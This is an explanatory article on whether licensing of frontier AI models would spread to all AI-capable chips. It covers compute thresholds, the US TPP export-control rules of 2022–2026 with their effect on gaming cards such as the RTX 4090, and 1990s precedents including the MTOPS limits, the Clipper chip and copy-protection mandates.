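# Licensing AI-capable hardware: do controls on frontier models spread to all AI chips?

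## What a licence on AI models or AI chips would control

AI licensing is the proposal that people and companies should need a government's permission before training or releasing a powerful artificial-intelligence model, or before buying, exporting or running the computer chips that such a model needs. This kind of licence is like a pilot's or a pharmacy's, and is unrelated to the copyright licences under which companies publish software. The US government already licenses some exports of AI chips. People disagree about whether licensing could be limited to models, and some critics expect it to spread to chips, including the ones in home computers.

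### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, chips process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. Running the model, called inference, means using the finished weights to answer a question or do a task. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress, reserves the term "frontier model" for the most capable models of a given time, and these usually take the most computing to train.

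Both activities consist mainly of multiplying and adding. Compute is the amount of this arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, was that of xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, the data-centre chip that analysts use as a standard unit, does at most about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 16,000 years to complete the run, and 100,000 would need about two months. In practice they would take longer, because no cluster keeps every chip at top speed.

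A legislator who wants to single out frontier models can therefore set a legal threshold for training compute. The US executive order of October 2023, since repealed, applied its reporting duty to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models above 10^25.

Running a model takes little compute per answer but a great deal in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 (plausible range 1.25 to 2.2 million). Roughly half of that year's compute went to serving about a billion users, and the other half went to research and development. Final training runs were probably the smaller part of the research and development half, since Epoch AI had found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. A licence that applies to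 the final training run of a large model would therefore cover only a modest share of the chips in use.

Running one copy of a model for one person takes much less hardware. How much less depends mainly on memory, since a model has to fit in a chip's memory to run at a useful speed. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes, more than the 80 on an H100 or the 24 on an RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card of 2022. A model with four billion weights, such as Google's Gemma3-4B, needs only 8 gigabytes and fits easily on the gaming card. Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the memory a model needs but somewhat lowers its quality.

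### Why chips are easier to count than software

Chips are the input to AI that a government can most easily find and withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to four properties: large stocks of chips are hard to hide, a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, a chip's speed is measurable, and very few firms make the best ones. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties to the same degree, because people can easily copy and share them.

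Amazon built the New Carlisle data centre for the AI company Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, it has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, 1.1 gigawatts of electrical capacity and capital costs of $35 billion. That is $50,000 for each H100-equivalent, and about as much electricity as 870,000 average American homes use. A data centre this large would be hard to build in secret. Further up the supply chain, there are very few suppliers. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?*

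Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download, alter and republish them. According to USCC, the Qwen family of open-weight models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had more than 100,000 derivatives on the sharing site Hugging Face by the end of 2025. That figure excludes copies on private disks.

The case for counting chips, however, is about data centres. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean only high-end, data-centre hardware, and they advise governments to exclude small-scale computing from any controls. Hardly any of what makes New Carlisle visible applies to a gaming card, which draws 450 watts inside a desktop computer and is sold in ordinary shops. A government could count such cards at the factory, but it would lose track of them soon after.

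### Licence, registration, reporting, and limits inside the chip

If the law requires a licence to buy 2,000 H100s, a company must apply and wait for a decision, and the licensing agency can refuse or attach conditions. Buying the chips without a licence is an offence even if the company does nothing harmful with them.

Under a registration rule, a company enters itself, or the serial numbers of its chips, on an official list. The agency learns who holds what but cannot stop the purchase. The international registry of AI chips that Sastry and colleagues discuss would be an example. Under a reporting rule, the company declares that it has bought chips or is about to start a training run above some size. Malaysia's trade minister announced a rule of this type in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres must disclose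 their power use and their imports of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that includes the H100 and the RTX 4090).

A technical limit built into a chip requires no application or declaration, because the hardware cannot do what is restricted. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, describe a chip that could keep fast connections with only a small number of other chips. Owners could use such chips for ordinary work but could not link thousands of them for one giant training run. No such chip existed when they wrote. Other designs combine the technical limit with the licence, so that a chip runs only while it holds a valid, signed permission.

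Real laws mix these forms. Under the US export rule of January 2025, a buyer abroad could order up to the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s with only a notice to the government, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. The imaginary company's 2,000 chips would have slightly exceeded that limit. The US government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Rules outside computing also spare small quantities. For example, BlueDot Impact notes that governments license large amounts of americium, a radioactive metal that could go into a dirty bomb, while households own smoke detectors that contain a trace of it.

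A reporting duty gives no one the power to refuse permission, so calling it licensing overstates the case. But registration and reporting could make licensing easier to introduce later, because an agency that wanted to license chips would first need to know who has them.

### Export control and domestic licensing

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, such as when a data centre sells its servers to another firm in the same country. A seller who needs a licence applies to BIS, which decides based on the chip, the destination and the customer.

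Domestic licensing would control what people may own or do within their own country. It could apply to an act, such as training a model above a threshold or releasing one to the public, or to an object, such as a chip that nobody could buy or switch on without a permit. Export rules require neither kind of licence for domestic activity, so a person in Ohio does not need permission from BIS to buy an H100 and run it there, however fast the chip is.

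BIS long held that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In November 2026 it departed from that position for data centres that serve companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority. Chips already installed in a foreign data centre can now need a new authorisation if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes. These changes bring export control closer to a domestic licence, which would regulate what owners do with chips, but they still concern computing abroad and place no duty on an American who uses a chip at home.

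### How the US rules score a chip

Either kind of law has to state which chips it covers. The US export rules do so with a score called total processing performance, or TPP, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can do in a second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the figure in trillions of operations per second that a manufacturer prints on a datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one and takes more circuitry to multiply.

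Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. According to a footnote in its datasheet, that figure assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero, and the rate without it is half as high. The BIS formula counts only the rate without sparsity, about 990 trillion. Multiplying 990 by 16, the number of bits, gives a TPP of about 15,800, which people commonly round to 16,000.

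The result is the same at 8 bits, where the H100 does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. At 64 bits, the format used for scientific simulation, the chip does only 67 trillion operations a second and would score about 4,300. BIS uses the highest value, so a maker cannot lower a chip's score by citing its lowest-scoring format.

The RTX 4090, a card for playing video games, performs 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations a second without sparsity, according to Nvidia's specification. Multiplying that by 16 gives its score of 5,285, which Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* also lists. The card therefore has a third of the score of a chip that companies buy by the hundred thousand to train frontier models. One threshold in the US control list is 4,800, so the card is controlled, though on lighter terms than a data-centre chip.

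Scores add up across chips, so a regulator can set a limit for a whole data centre. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to the foreign companies it targets. That is about 750 H100s or 2,270 RTX 4090s. TPP measures calculation speed but leaves out memory and the rate at which chips pass data to each other. An H100 exchanges data with other H100s at 900 gigabytes a second over a dedicated link, whereas the RTX 4090, a gaming card, has only the ordinary expansion slot of a desktop computer. TPP therefore overstates how useful the gaming cards are for training a very large model. It is a fairer guide for running a small model at home, where one card is enough.

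### The slide argument

In the slide argument, critics claim that licensing would spread in three steps. A government begins by licensing frontier models. As training gets cheaper and smaller models catch up, it must license all models. Since it cannot keep track of software that anyone can copy, it must then license the hardware that can run the models.

The computer security specialist Alec Muffett attacked the article *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, by Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, in a blog post of the same title. He predicted the last step of the slide, laws on how much computing power a person may have at home. The article had recommended that governments exempt small-scale computing. But the slide argument is about what later governments will do when a first rule stops working, whatever its advocates wanted. The prediction would be wrong if a government let a threshold go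 out of date without lowering it, or widened its rules on models but left chips alone. Governments have already faced outdated controls on computing, beginning with the export limits on fast computers in the 1990s, and their responses are on record.

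## 1990s to 2011: export limits, the Clipper chip and copy-protection mandates

### Export limits on fast computers

In 1992 an American company needed a licence to export any computer that scored above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Officials calculated the score from a machine's design, much as BIS now calculates TPP for a chip. They feared that foreign governments would use fast computers to simulate nuclear explosions and design weapons (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). The rule was fairly easy to administer at first because only a few supercomputers existed and US firms had built almost all of them.

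From January 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in tier 1 could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 2, which included much of Latin America, Asia and Africa, had a generous limit. Tier 3 had a lower limit and covered 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Tier 4 states, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost no computers. The table shows the score above which a sale needed a licence, and its figures from 1996 are for tier 3. Known weapons programmes faced stricter rules throughout.

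| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| August 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers (6,500 from January 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. It had to rise quickly because ordinary computers kept reaching it. Intel's Pentium III Xeon, a chip for business machines, went from 1,167 to 1,710 MTOPS within about six months in 1999, and manufacturers were putting two, four or eight of them in one server. In the Federal Register (2000), the Commerce Department described a commitment to review the limits every six months to keep up with microprocessors. The 2002 limit was reportedly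 based on a single product, a popular server that scored 190,000 MTOPS with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit.

Congress tightened the rules once. In 1997 several US firms shipped computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to military users in China. A defence act passed that November required sellers to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even to a civilian. Officials had ten days to respond, and if any reviewing agency objected, the seller had to apply for a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check afterwards that each computer was where the seller had said it would be.

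The House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (1999), the transcript of an October hearing, covers the first 13 months, when sellers submitted 938 notices. The agencies let 828 of the sales go ahead and required licence applications for 101. They approved 16 of those applications, refused 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which blocked the sales. Nine notices were incomplete. By November 1998, inspectors had made follow-up visits to only 104 of the 390 computers exported in the previous fiscal year, and most of the unvisited ones were in China.

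### The Power Mac G4

Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for homes and offices, on 31 August 1999. *Prepared Statement of Dan Hoydysh* (Hoydysh, 1999) put the 450 MHz version at 2,775 MTOPS. Hoydysh spoke for a coalition of computer makers that included Apple, and he wanted the limits raised. IBM was also selling a home computer, with an AMD chip, that scored 2,130. Both were above the 2,000 MTOPS at which the notices began.

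Under the export rule in force at the time, only military buyers and tier 4 countries needed a licence for a Power Mac G4. The Bureau of Export Administration's (now BIS) *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) let civilians in tier 3 countries receive computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence, as long as the seller gave notice first. The popular story that the Pentagon banned sales to 50 countries, which Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* retells, is therefore wrong. Apple's television advertisement was also wrong to claim that the US government had for the first time classified a personal computer as a weapon. As TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* points out, export law also covered civilian goods that could add to a country's military potential, so being on the list did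 not make the computer a weapon.

The notices still caused trouble for mass-produced products. A seller had to name the final user at the time of export, but computer makers sold to distributors, who sold to other distributors. Hoydysh told the House committee that companies had lost sales and had sometimes removed features to bring a product below the limit.

President Clinton had announced a higher limit on 1 July, two months before the G4 went on sale. The law gave Congress 180 days to review the change, so the notice level did not rise from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS until 23 January 2000. By then the G4 had been over the limit for less than five months. The Bureau of Export Administration said it chose the new figure because computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less were so widely on sale that they had become "uncontrollable".

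Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, objected at the hearing. He said that the notices had stopped sales to an Indian company that ran plutonium-producing reactors and to a Chinese institute that made rocket casings, and that the higher limit would send at least 100 American computers to military and weapons sites. He added that the industry had predicted in 1995 that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997, and that in 1999 they still were not.

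Nobody in the discussion argued for controlling home computers. Stephen Bryen, a former head of the Pentagon's technology-security office, wanted strict limits on machines with tens or hundreds of processors. He saw no purpose in controlling desktop computers, because factories around the world made them.

### Clusters of uncontrolled computers

Buyers could also get round the limit by linking many small computers, none of which needed a licence, into a cluster. This workaround is closer to the slide argument. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report from Congress's audit agency, called the control system ineffective for this reason. People had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on general sale, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

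On a slippery slope, the government would next have licensed the small machines. Instead, officials and advisers considered several other measures, including limits on the network equipment that joins computers together. Critics replied that foreign firms sold the same equipment cheaply. A panel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended ending the computer export limits altogether. In January 2001 Clinton said he too favoured ending them, but the 1997 act prevented that. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions.

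So the limits remained in place but covered less and less. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), from December 2003 a computer of up to 190,000 MTOPS could be exported without a licence except to embargoed and sanctioned countries.

In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced MTOPS with a new score. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) bases the score on each processor's peak number of 64-bit additions and multiplications per second, in trillions. That number is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others, and the results are added up. The new limit was 0.75, which a vector supercomputer reached at about 0.83 trillion operations a second and a machine with ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion. The agency chose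 this limit partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary computers were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest machines. It also deleted the special section on high-performance computers, partly because people with personal computers kept asking what it meant for them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the limit again after an international agreement in December 2009. In later versions of the common international list, the limit was 29, nearly 40 times the 2006 figure.

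The export threshold on computing hardware went out of date repeatedly over two decades, and each time the government stopped controlling the smaller machines. This is strong evidence that an outdated threshold need not lead to tighter control of ordinary hardware. The precedent is weaker because these were export rules, so every extra restriction gave sales to foreign competitors, and a well-organised industry lobbied against them.

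The government also never settled how much computing power was dangerous. GAO complained in 2000 that the President's reports to Congress did not explain how the military uses of faster computers would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis, and its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the President had not fully met the law's requirements. Raising the limit as everyone's computers get faster makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of rivals, but if a certain amount of computing power is dangerous in anyone's hands, a higher limit no longer guards against that danger. People who want to license AI because a given model could help someone build a weapon are worried about a danger of this second kind, so they would find it harder to accept the 1990s solution of raising the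 limit.

### The Clipper chip

In the 1990s the US government also tried to control encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but the law treated it as a munition, and a company needed a State Department licence to export it. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, note that manufacturers did not want to make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for foreigners, so they often sold only the weak one. The export rule therefore also limited what Americans could buy.

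In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed a replacement, and the government persuaded AT&T to switch. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the scheme as "a voluntary program" (quoted in ACM 1994). The scheme's first product was the Clipper chip.

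Clipper relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains how it worked. Every chip had its own permanent key, and two agencies each held half of it. For each call, the two chips used a temporary key to encrypt the conversation. They also had to send a block of data containing the chip's serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the permanent key. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call without a valid block. Police with legal authority could record the call, read the serial number and ask each agency for its half of the permanent key. They could then combine the halves to unlock the temporary key and listen to the conversation.

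AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the system. Its device cost more than $1,000, and the government promised to buy a large number of them as an incentive. Critics asked why criminals would choose a system that the government had announced it could read. They also distrusted a secret NSA cipher and doubted that anyone could protect a database of everybody's keys. Chips were an expensive way to encrypt when ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to do it in software. In 1994 Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, showed that users could bypass the part of the design that guaranteed the government's access.

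By then free software had made the scheme look hopeless. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had spread around the world despite the export rules. The customs service investigated Zimmermann for three years, and prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without charges. Federal judges disagreed about whether the rules were constitutional. In California, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the encryption licensing scheme violated the First Amendment.

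The Clipper chip was defunct by 1996, according to the digital-rights group EFF, though the government kept trying other forms of key escrow for another year or so. Jarvis and Martin think the deciding factor was the computer industry's argument that foreign customers would not buy products if the US government held the encryption keys. Their evidence includes about a dozen interviews with people involved, some of whom had reputations to defend.

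The Clipper chip was never compulsory, but the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wanted stricter controls. A classified report from 1992 argued for prohibiting encryption that police could not read. That would have taken policy from a voluntary chip to a ban on ordinary software, but Congress never passed such a law.

### Copy protection on every device

Lawmakers came closer to a rule for all computers when they tried to protect films and music. In March 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina introduced the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act. It would have banned the sale of any "digital media device" without built-in copy protection that met a federal standard. The definition covered hardware or software that could copy, convert or access copyrighted works in digital form, which includes practically every computer. If industry had not agreed on a standard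 within about a year, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have set one. Computer companies fought the bill, and it never came to a vote.

In November 2003 the FCC adopted a narrower rule, requiring devices able to receive digital television, including computers with a tuner card, to recognise the broadcast flag. This was a marker in the television signal indicating that receivers should limit copying and redistribution of the programme. The American Library Association and other groups sued, and on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before manufacturers had to comply, the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down. The judges held that Congress had given the FCC power over the transmission of broadcasts, but not over what a device does with a programme after receiving it. Supporters asked Congress to grant that power, but it did not, and the FCC removed the rule from its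 books in 2011.

Device mandates have succeeded for simpler devices. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to include a system that blocks copies of copies. The record industry tried to apply that law to a portable music player, but a federal appeals court refused in 1999, partly because the player copied music from a computer's hard drive and the law did not cover computers.

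### Satellites

A control can also expand and stay that way for years. In 1998, after reports that two American companies, Loral and Hughes, might have passed on rocket technology when they launched satellites on Chinese rockets, Congress moved all commercial communications satellites onto the munitions list, alongside missiles and fighter jets. This placed them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also applied to American parts in foreign products. The maker of a European satellite with one controlled American component therefore needed US government approval to sell it or launch it from China.

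Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free". The French company Alcatel built one that flew on a Chinese rocket in 2005. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the 1998 change, wrote in Townhall that it undermined the American satellite industry and that Congress took nearly 15 years to reform it. Tiahrt uses this history to argue against new controls on AI chips, and how much of the industry's decline came from ITAR is open to dispute. The President could raise the MTOPS limits on computers after reporting to Congress, but the satellite law gave the executive no way to loosen the rule by itself.

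### Doctorow's argument

In December 2011 the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow gave a talk at a hackers' conference in Berlin, *The Coming War on General Computation*, that drew a general theory from the copy-protection fights. Doctorow (2011) says legislators judge a rule about a technology they do not understand by asking whether it will work and whether it will damage everything else. A ban on hands-free phones in cars passes the second test because a car without one is still a car. A law that wheels must not work for bank robbers fails it because nobody knows how to make such a wheel.

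Doctorow says legislators treat a computer like a car and think of a program as a feature that the manufacturer can leave out, but a computer behaves more like a wheel. A general-purpose computer can run any program, and nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those the law forbids. The nearest substitute is a complete computer with extra software that monitors its owner and blocks certain instructions. Doctorow calls this spyware, and his best example is Sony, which put hidden software on six million music CDs to stop people from copying them.

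Doctorow then explains why one failed rule leads to another. A company that locks a film with encryption has to hide the key, which is somewhere inside the customer's own computer. It then has to stop people who find the key from unlocking the film, sharing it, and telling others how they did it. Each step needs a new restriction, and supporters can always blame failure on the last rule being too weak. He expected the demands to grow when industries more powerful than Hollywood, or governments worried about 3D-printed guns and home-made organisms, also wanted restrictions.

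One objection is that companies sell computers that run only approved programs, such as games consoles and many phones, and people buy them in enormous numbers. Doctorow answers that such a machine is still a full computer, with a lock that someone other than its owner controls. That seems right as a description, but it also means a law could require the lock. Modern proposals for AI chips that need a licence to run would put a similar lock in the hardware.

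The copy-protection case supports him best. Legislators found that they could not control files, so they tried to regulate devices with a bill that covered nearly every computer. But the case supports only half of his prediction, because the bill died and the court struck down the rule. Clipper partly supports him. The government tried to move control from software into a chip, and the FBI wanted to ban the alternatives, but the scheme stayed voluntary and collapsed because hardly anyone bought the chip. The satellite controls widened after a scandal and proved hard to undo, which gives the slippery-slope argument some general support, but they had nothing to do with computers that run forbidden programs.

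The MTOPS limits are evidence against his argument. Officials can enforce a limit on computer speed without knowing what program a computer is running, so they avoid the impossible task he describes. They only have to choose a maximum speed, and they raised it when home computers passed it. A rule against running an unlicensed AI model would be a rule about programs, so his argument would apply to it in full once such a model could run on an ordinary computer.

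## 2022 to 2024: export licences for AI chips reach gaming cards

The export limit on fast computers still exists. By October 2023 it had risen from 0.75 in 2006 to 70, measured by the score that replaced MTOPS. That score counts only 64-bit arithmetic, and one H100 reaches about 60 at most. AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the limit hardly affected the chips that AI companies wanted. In 2022 the US government wrote a separate control for those chips, which it widened over the next two years while continuing to relax the old limit.

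### October 2022: a speed test and a link test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect on 7 October 2022. It added item 3A090, for high-performance chips, to the list of goods that can need an export licence. The item covered a chip only if it met two tests.

One test was speed. The chip's trillions of operations a second, multiplied by their bit length, had to come to 4,800 or more. This score was an early version of TPP. A chip could reach it with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The other test was how fast the chip could exchange data with chips other than its own memory. The threshold was 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions and all connections.

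The link test made sense for large training runs. In these runs, thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so a fast chip with slow links sits idle much of the time.

The rule required a licence for sales to China, and BIS would refuse applications by default. Computers that contained a 3A090 chip fell under a separate item, 4A090. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so BIS also relied on a "foreign direct product" rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools.

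Bureau of Industry and Security officials justified the licence requirements on military and human-rights grounds, saying China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. They also argued that China deliberately mixes its civilian and military industries, making it hard for sellers to know where a product will end up.

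The same rule listed much weaker chips under item 3A991, which covers any chip that does at least 8 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's GTX 1080, a gaming card from 2016, already did. Ordinary gaming cards have therefore been on the US control list since 2022, but the new entry required a licence only for exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea, so it has had little effect on the people who buy them.

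### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia's main data-centre chips met both tests. The A100 did 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992. Its dedicated links carried 600 gigabytes a second, and its expansion slot could carry another 64 gigabytes.

About a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It was an A100 with its dedicated links cut to 400 gigabytes a second, for a total transfer rate of 464. The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. Nvidia cut its links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, and its newer type of slot added 128, for a total of 528. Both chips kept all the speed that counted toward the score.

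The rule also covered chips that someone could reprogram to reach 600, so Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. Nvidia could therefore legally sell the H800 in China without a licence, but not the A100, even though the H800's score was three times as high. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train V3, a large model it released in December 2024.

### October 2023: total performance and performance density

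The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the first rule a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the agency had learned that some chips the first rule didn't control could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. BIS wanted to "close loopholes" and make the controls last, according to a passage quoted on the legal-news site Mondaq.

BIS dropped the link test, as National Law Review notes, but kept the 4,800 limit, now measured in TPP. A data-centre chip above 4,800 needed a licence no matter how slow its links were.

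A TPP limit alone would have let a maker sell many small chips, each below 4,800, that together did the work of a large one. BIS addressed this by also using performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 on 814 square millimetres, a density of 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit, but its density would still be 19.4 because TPP and area would fall by the same factor.

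Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 faces the strictest terms if its density is 5.92 or more. A maker can lower the density by spreading the same calculation over more silicon, but that costs more. Adding cheap, old-fashioned silicon does not help, because the area includes only parts with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type in modern chips. An H100 split into ten chips would fall below the 1,600 floor, at about 1,580 each, though joining them up again would be slow and expensive.

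The table shows what the 2023 rule required for a sale to China.

| Type of chip | Licence, with refusal presumed | Notice to BIS and a 25-day wait | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed or marketed for data centres | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Anything lower |
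| Not designed or marketed for data centres | None | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP below 4,800 |

Dropping the link test was enough to cover the A800 and H800, because both chips already had a TPP above 4,800. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the density threshold would capture them. That threshold extended the controls to smaller data-centre chips. Nvidia's L4, which draws only 72 watts, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6. It had been far outside the 2022 rule, and it now fell into the strictest category.

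BIS also tried to close routes through other countries, after reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The new rule required licences for sales to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, although BIS would normally approve them. It also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, and BIS would refuse those by default.

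The rule was due to take effect on 17 November. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls on data-centre chips scoring 4,800 or more applied at once, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The chips affected included the A100, A800, H100 and H800, but not the RTX 4090. Nvidia might have to cancel $5 billion of Chinese orders, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2023).

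### The RTX 4090

Nvidia put the RTX 4090 on sale on 12 October 2022, five days after the first rule took effect. Its score of 5,285 was above the 4,800 threshold, but the 2022 rule did not cover it because its only fast connection, the expansion slot, runs at 64 gigabytes a second, about a tenth of the link limit. Once BIS dropped the link test, the card's score alone was enough to bring it under the controls. Nvidia (2023) told investors on 17 October that the new rule covered the RTX 4090.

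The table compares it with other Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds, link rates and chip areas. The last two columns give the terms for a civilian buyer in China.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 | 6.0 | None | Licence |
| H100 | 15,800 | 1,028 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
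| H800 | 15,800 | 528 | 19.4 | None | Licence |
| L4 | 1,940 | 64 | 6.6 | None | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 64 | 8.7 | None | Notice |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 64 | 7.7 | Not yet on sale | None |
| RTX 4070 | 1,865 | 64 | 6.3 | None | None |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deliberately covered the gaming card. It created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which it described as being for "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). BIS reasoned that a buyer with enough money could train large AI systems even on less powerful chips, so the government should at least see who was ordering them.

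To use the exception, a seller needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment to China. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review the sale. If they do not object, the seller receives a confirmation number and can ship; otherwise it must apply for a licence. Military buyers cannot receive cards this way. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year.

The agency can stop the sale, so this is more than a reporting duty. It closely resembles the notices Congress required in 1997 for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, but with 25 days instead of ten. It is awkward for mass-market goods for the same reason those notices were. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing*, which describes changes BIS made in April 2024, one notice can cover several shipments only if they go to the same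 end user. A shop selling graphics cards to the public does not know its end users in advance.

Nvidia instead made a slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, and released it at the end of December 2023. It has the same top clock speed as the original but only 14,592 processing cores enabled, compared with 16,384, which gives it a TPP of about 4,707 (5,285 × 14,592/16,384). That is 93 points below the 4,800 threshold, which the original exceeds by 485, so Nvidia could sell the new card in China without a notice.

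The D version owes this to the exemption for chips outside the data-centre category. Its density of 7.7 would otherwise have put it in the strictest category, along with cheaper cards such as the RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card with a TPP of 1,865 and a density of 6.3. Without the exemption, a Chinese buyer would have needed a US licence for the RTX 4070, and BIS would have presumed that it should refuse. The L4 uses the same silicon design as the RTX 4070 but needs a licence because it is a data-centre product.

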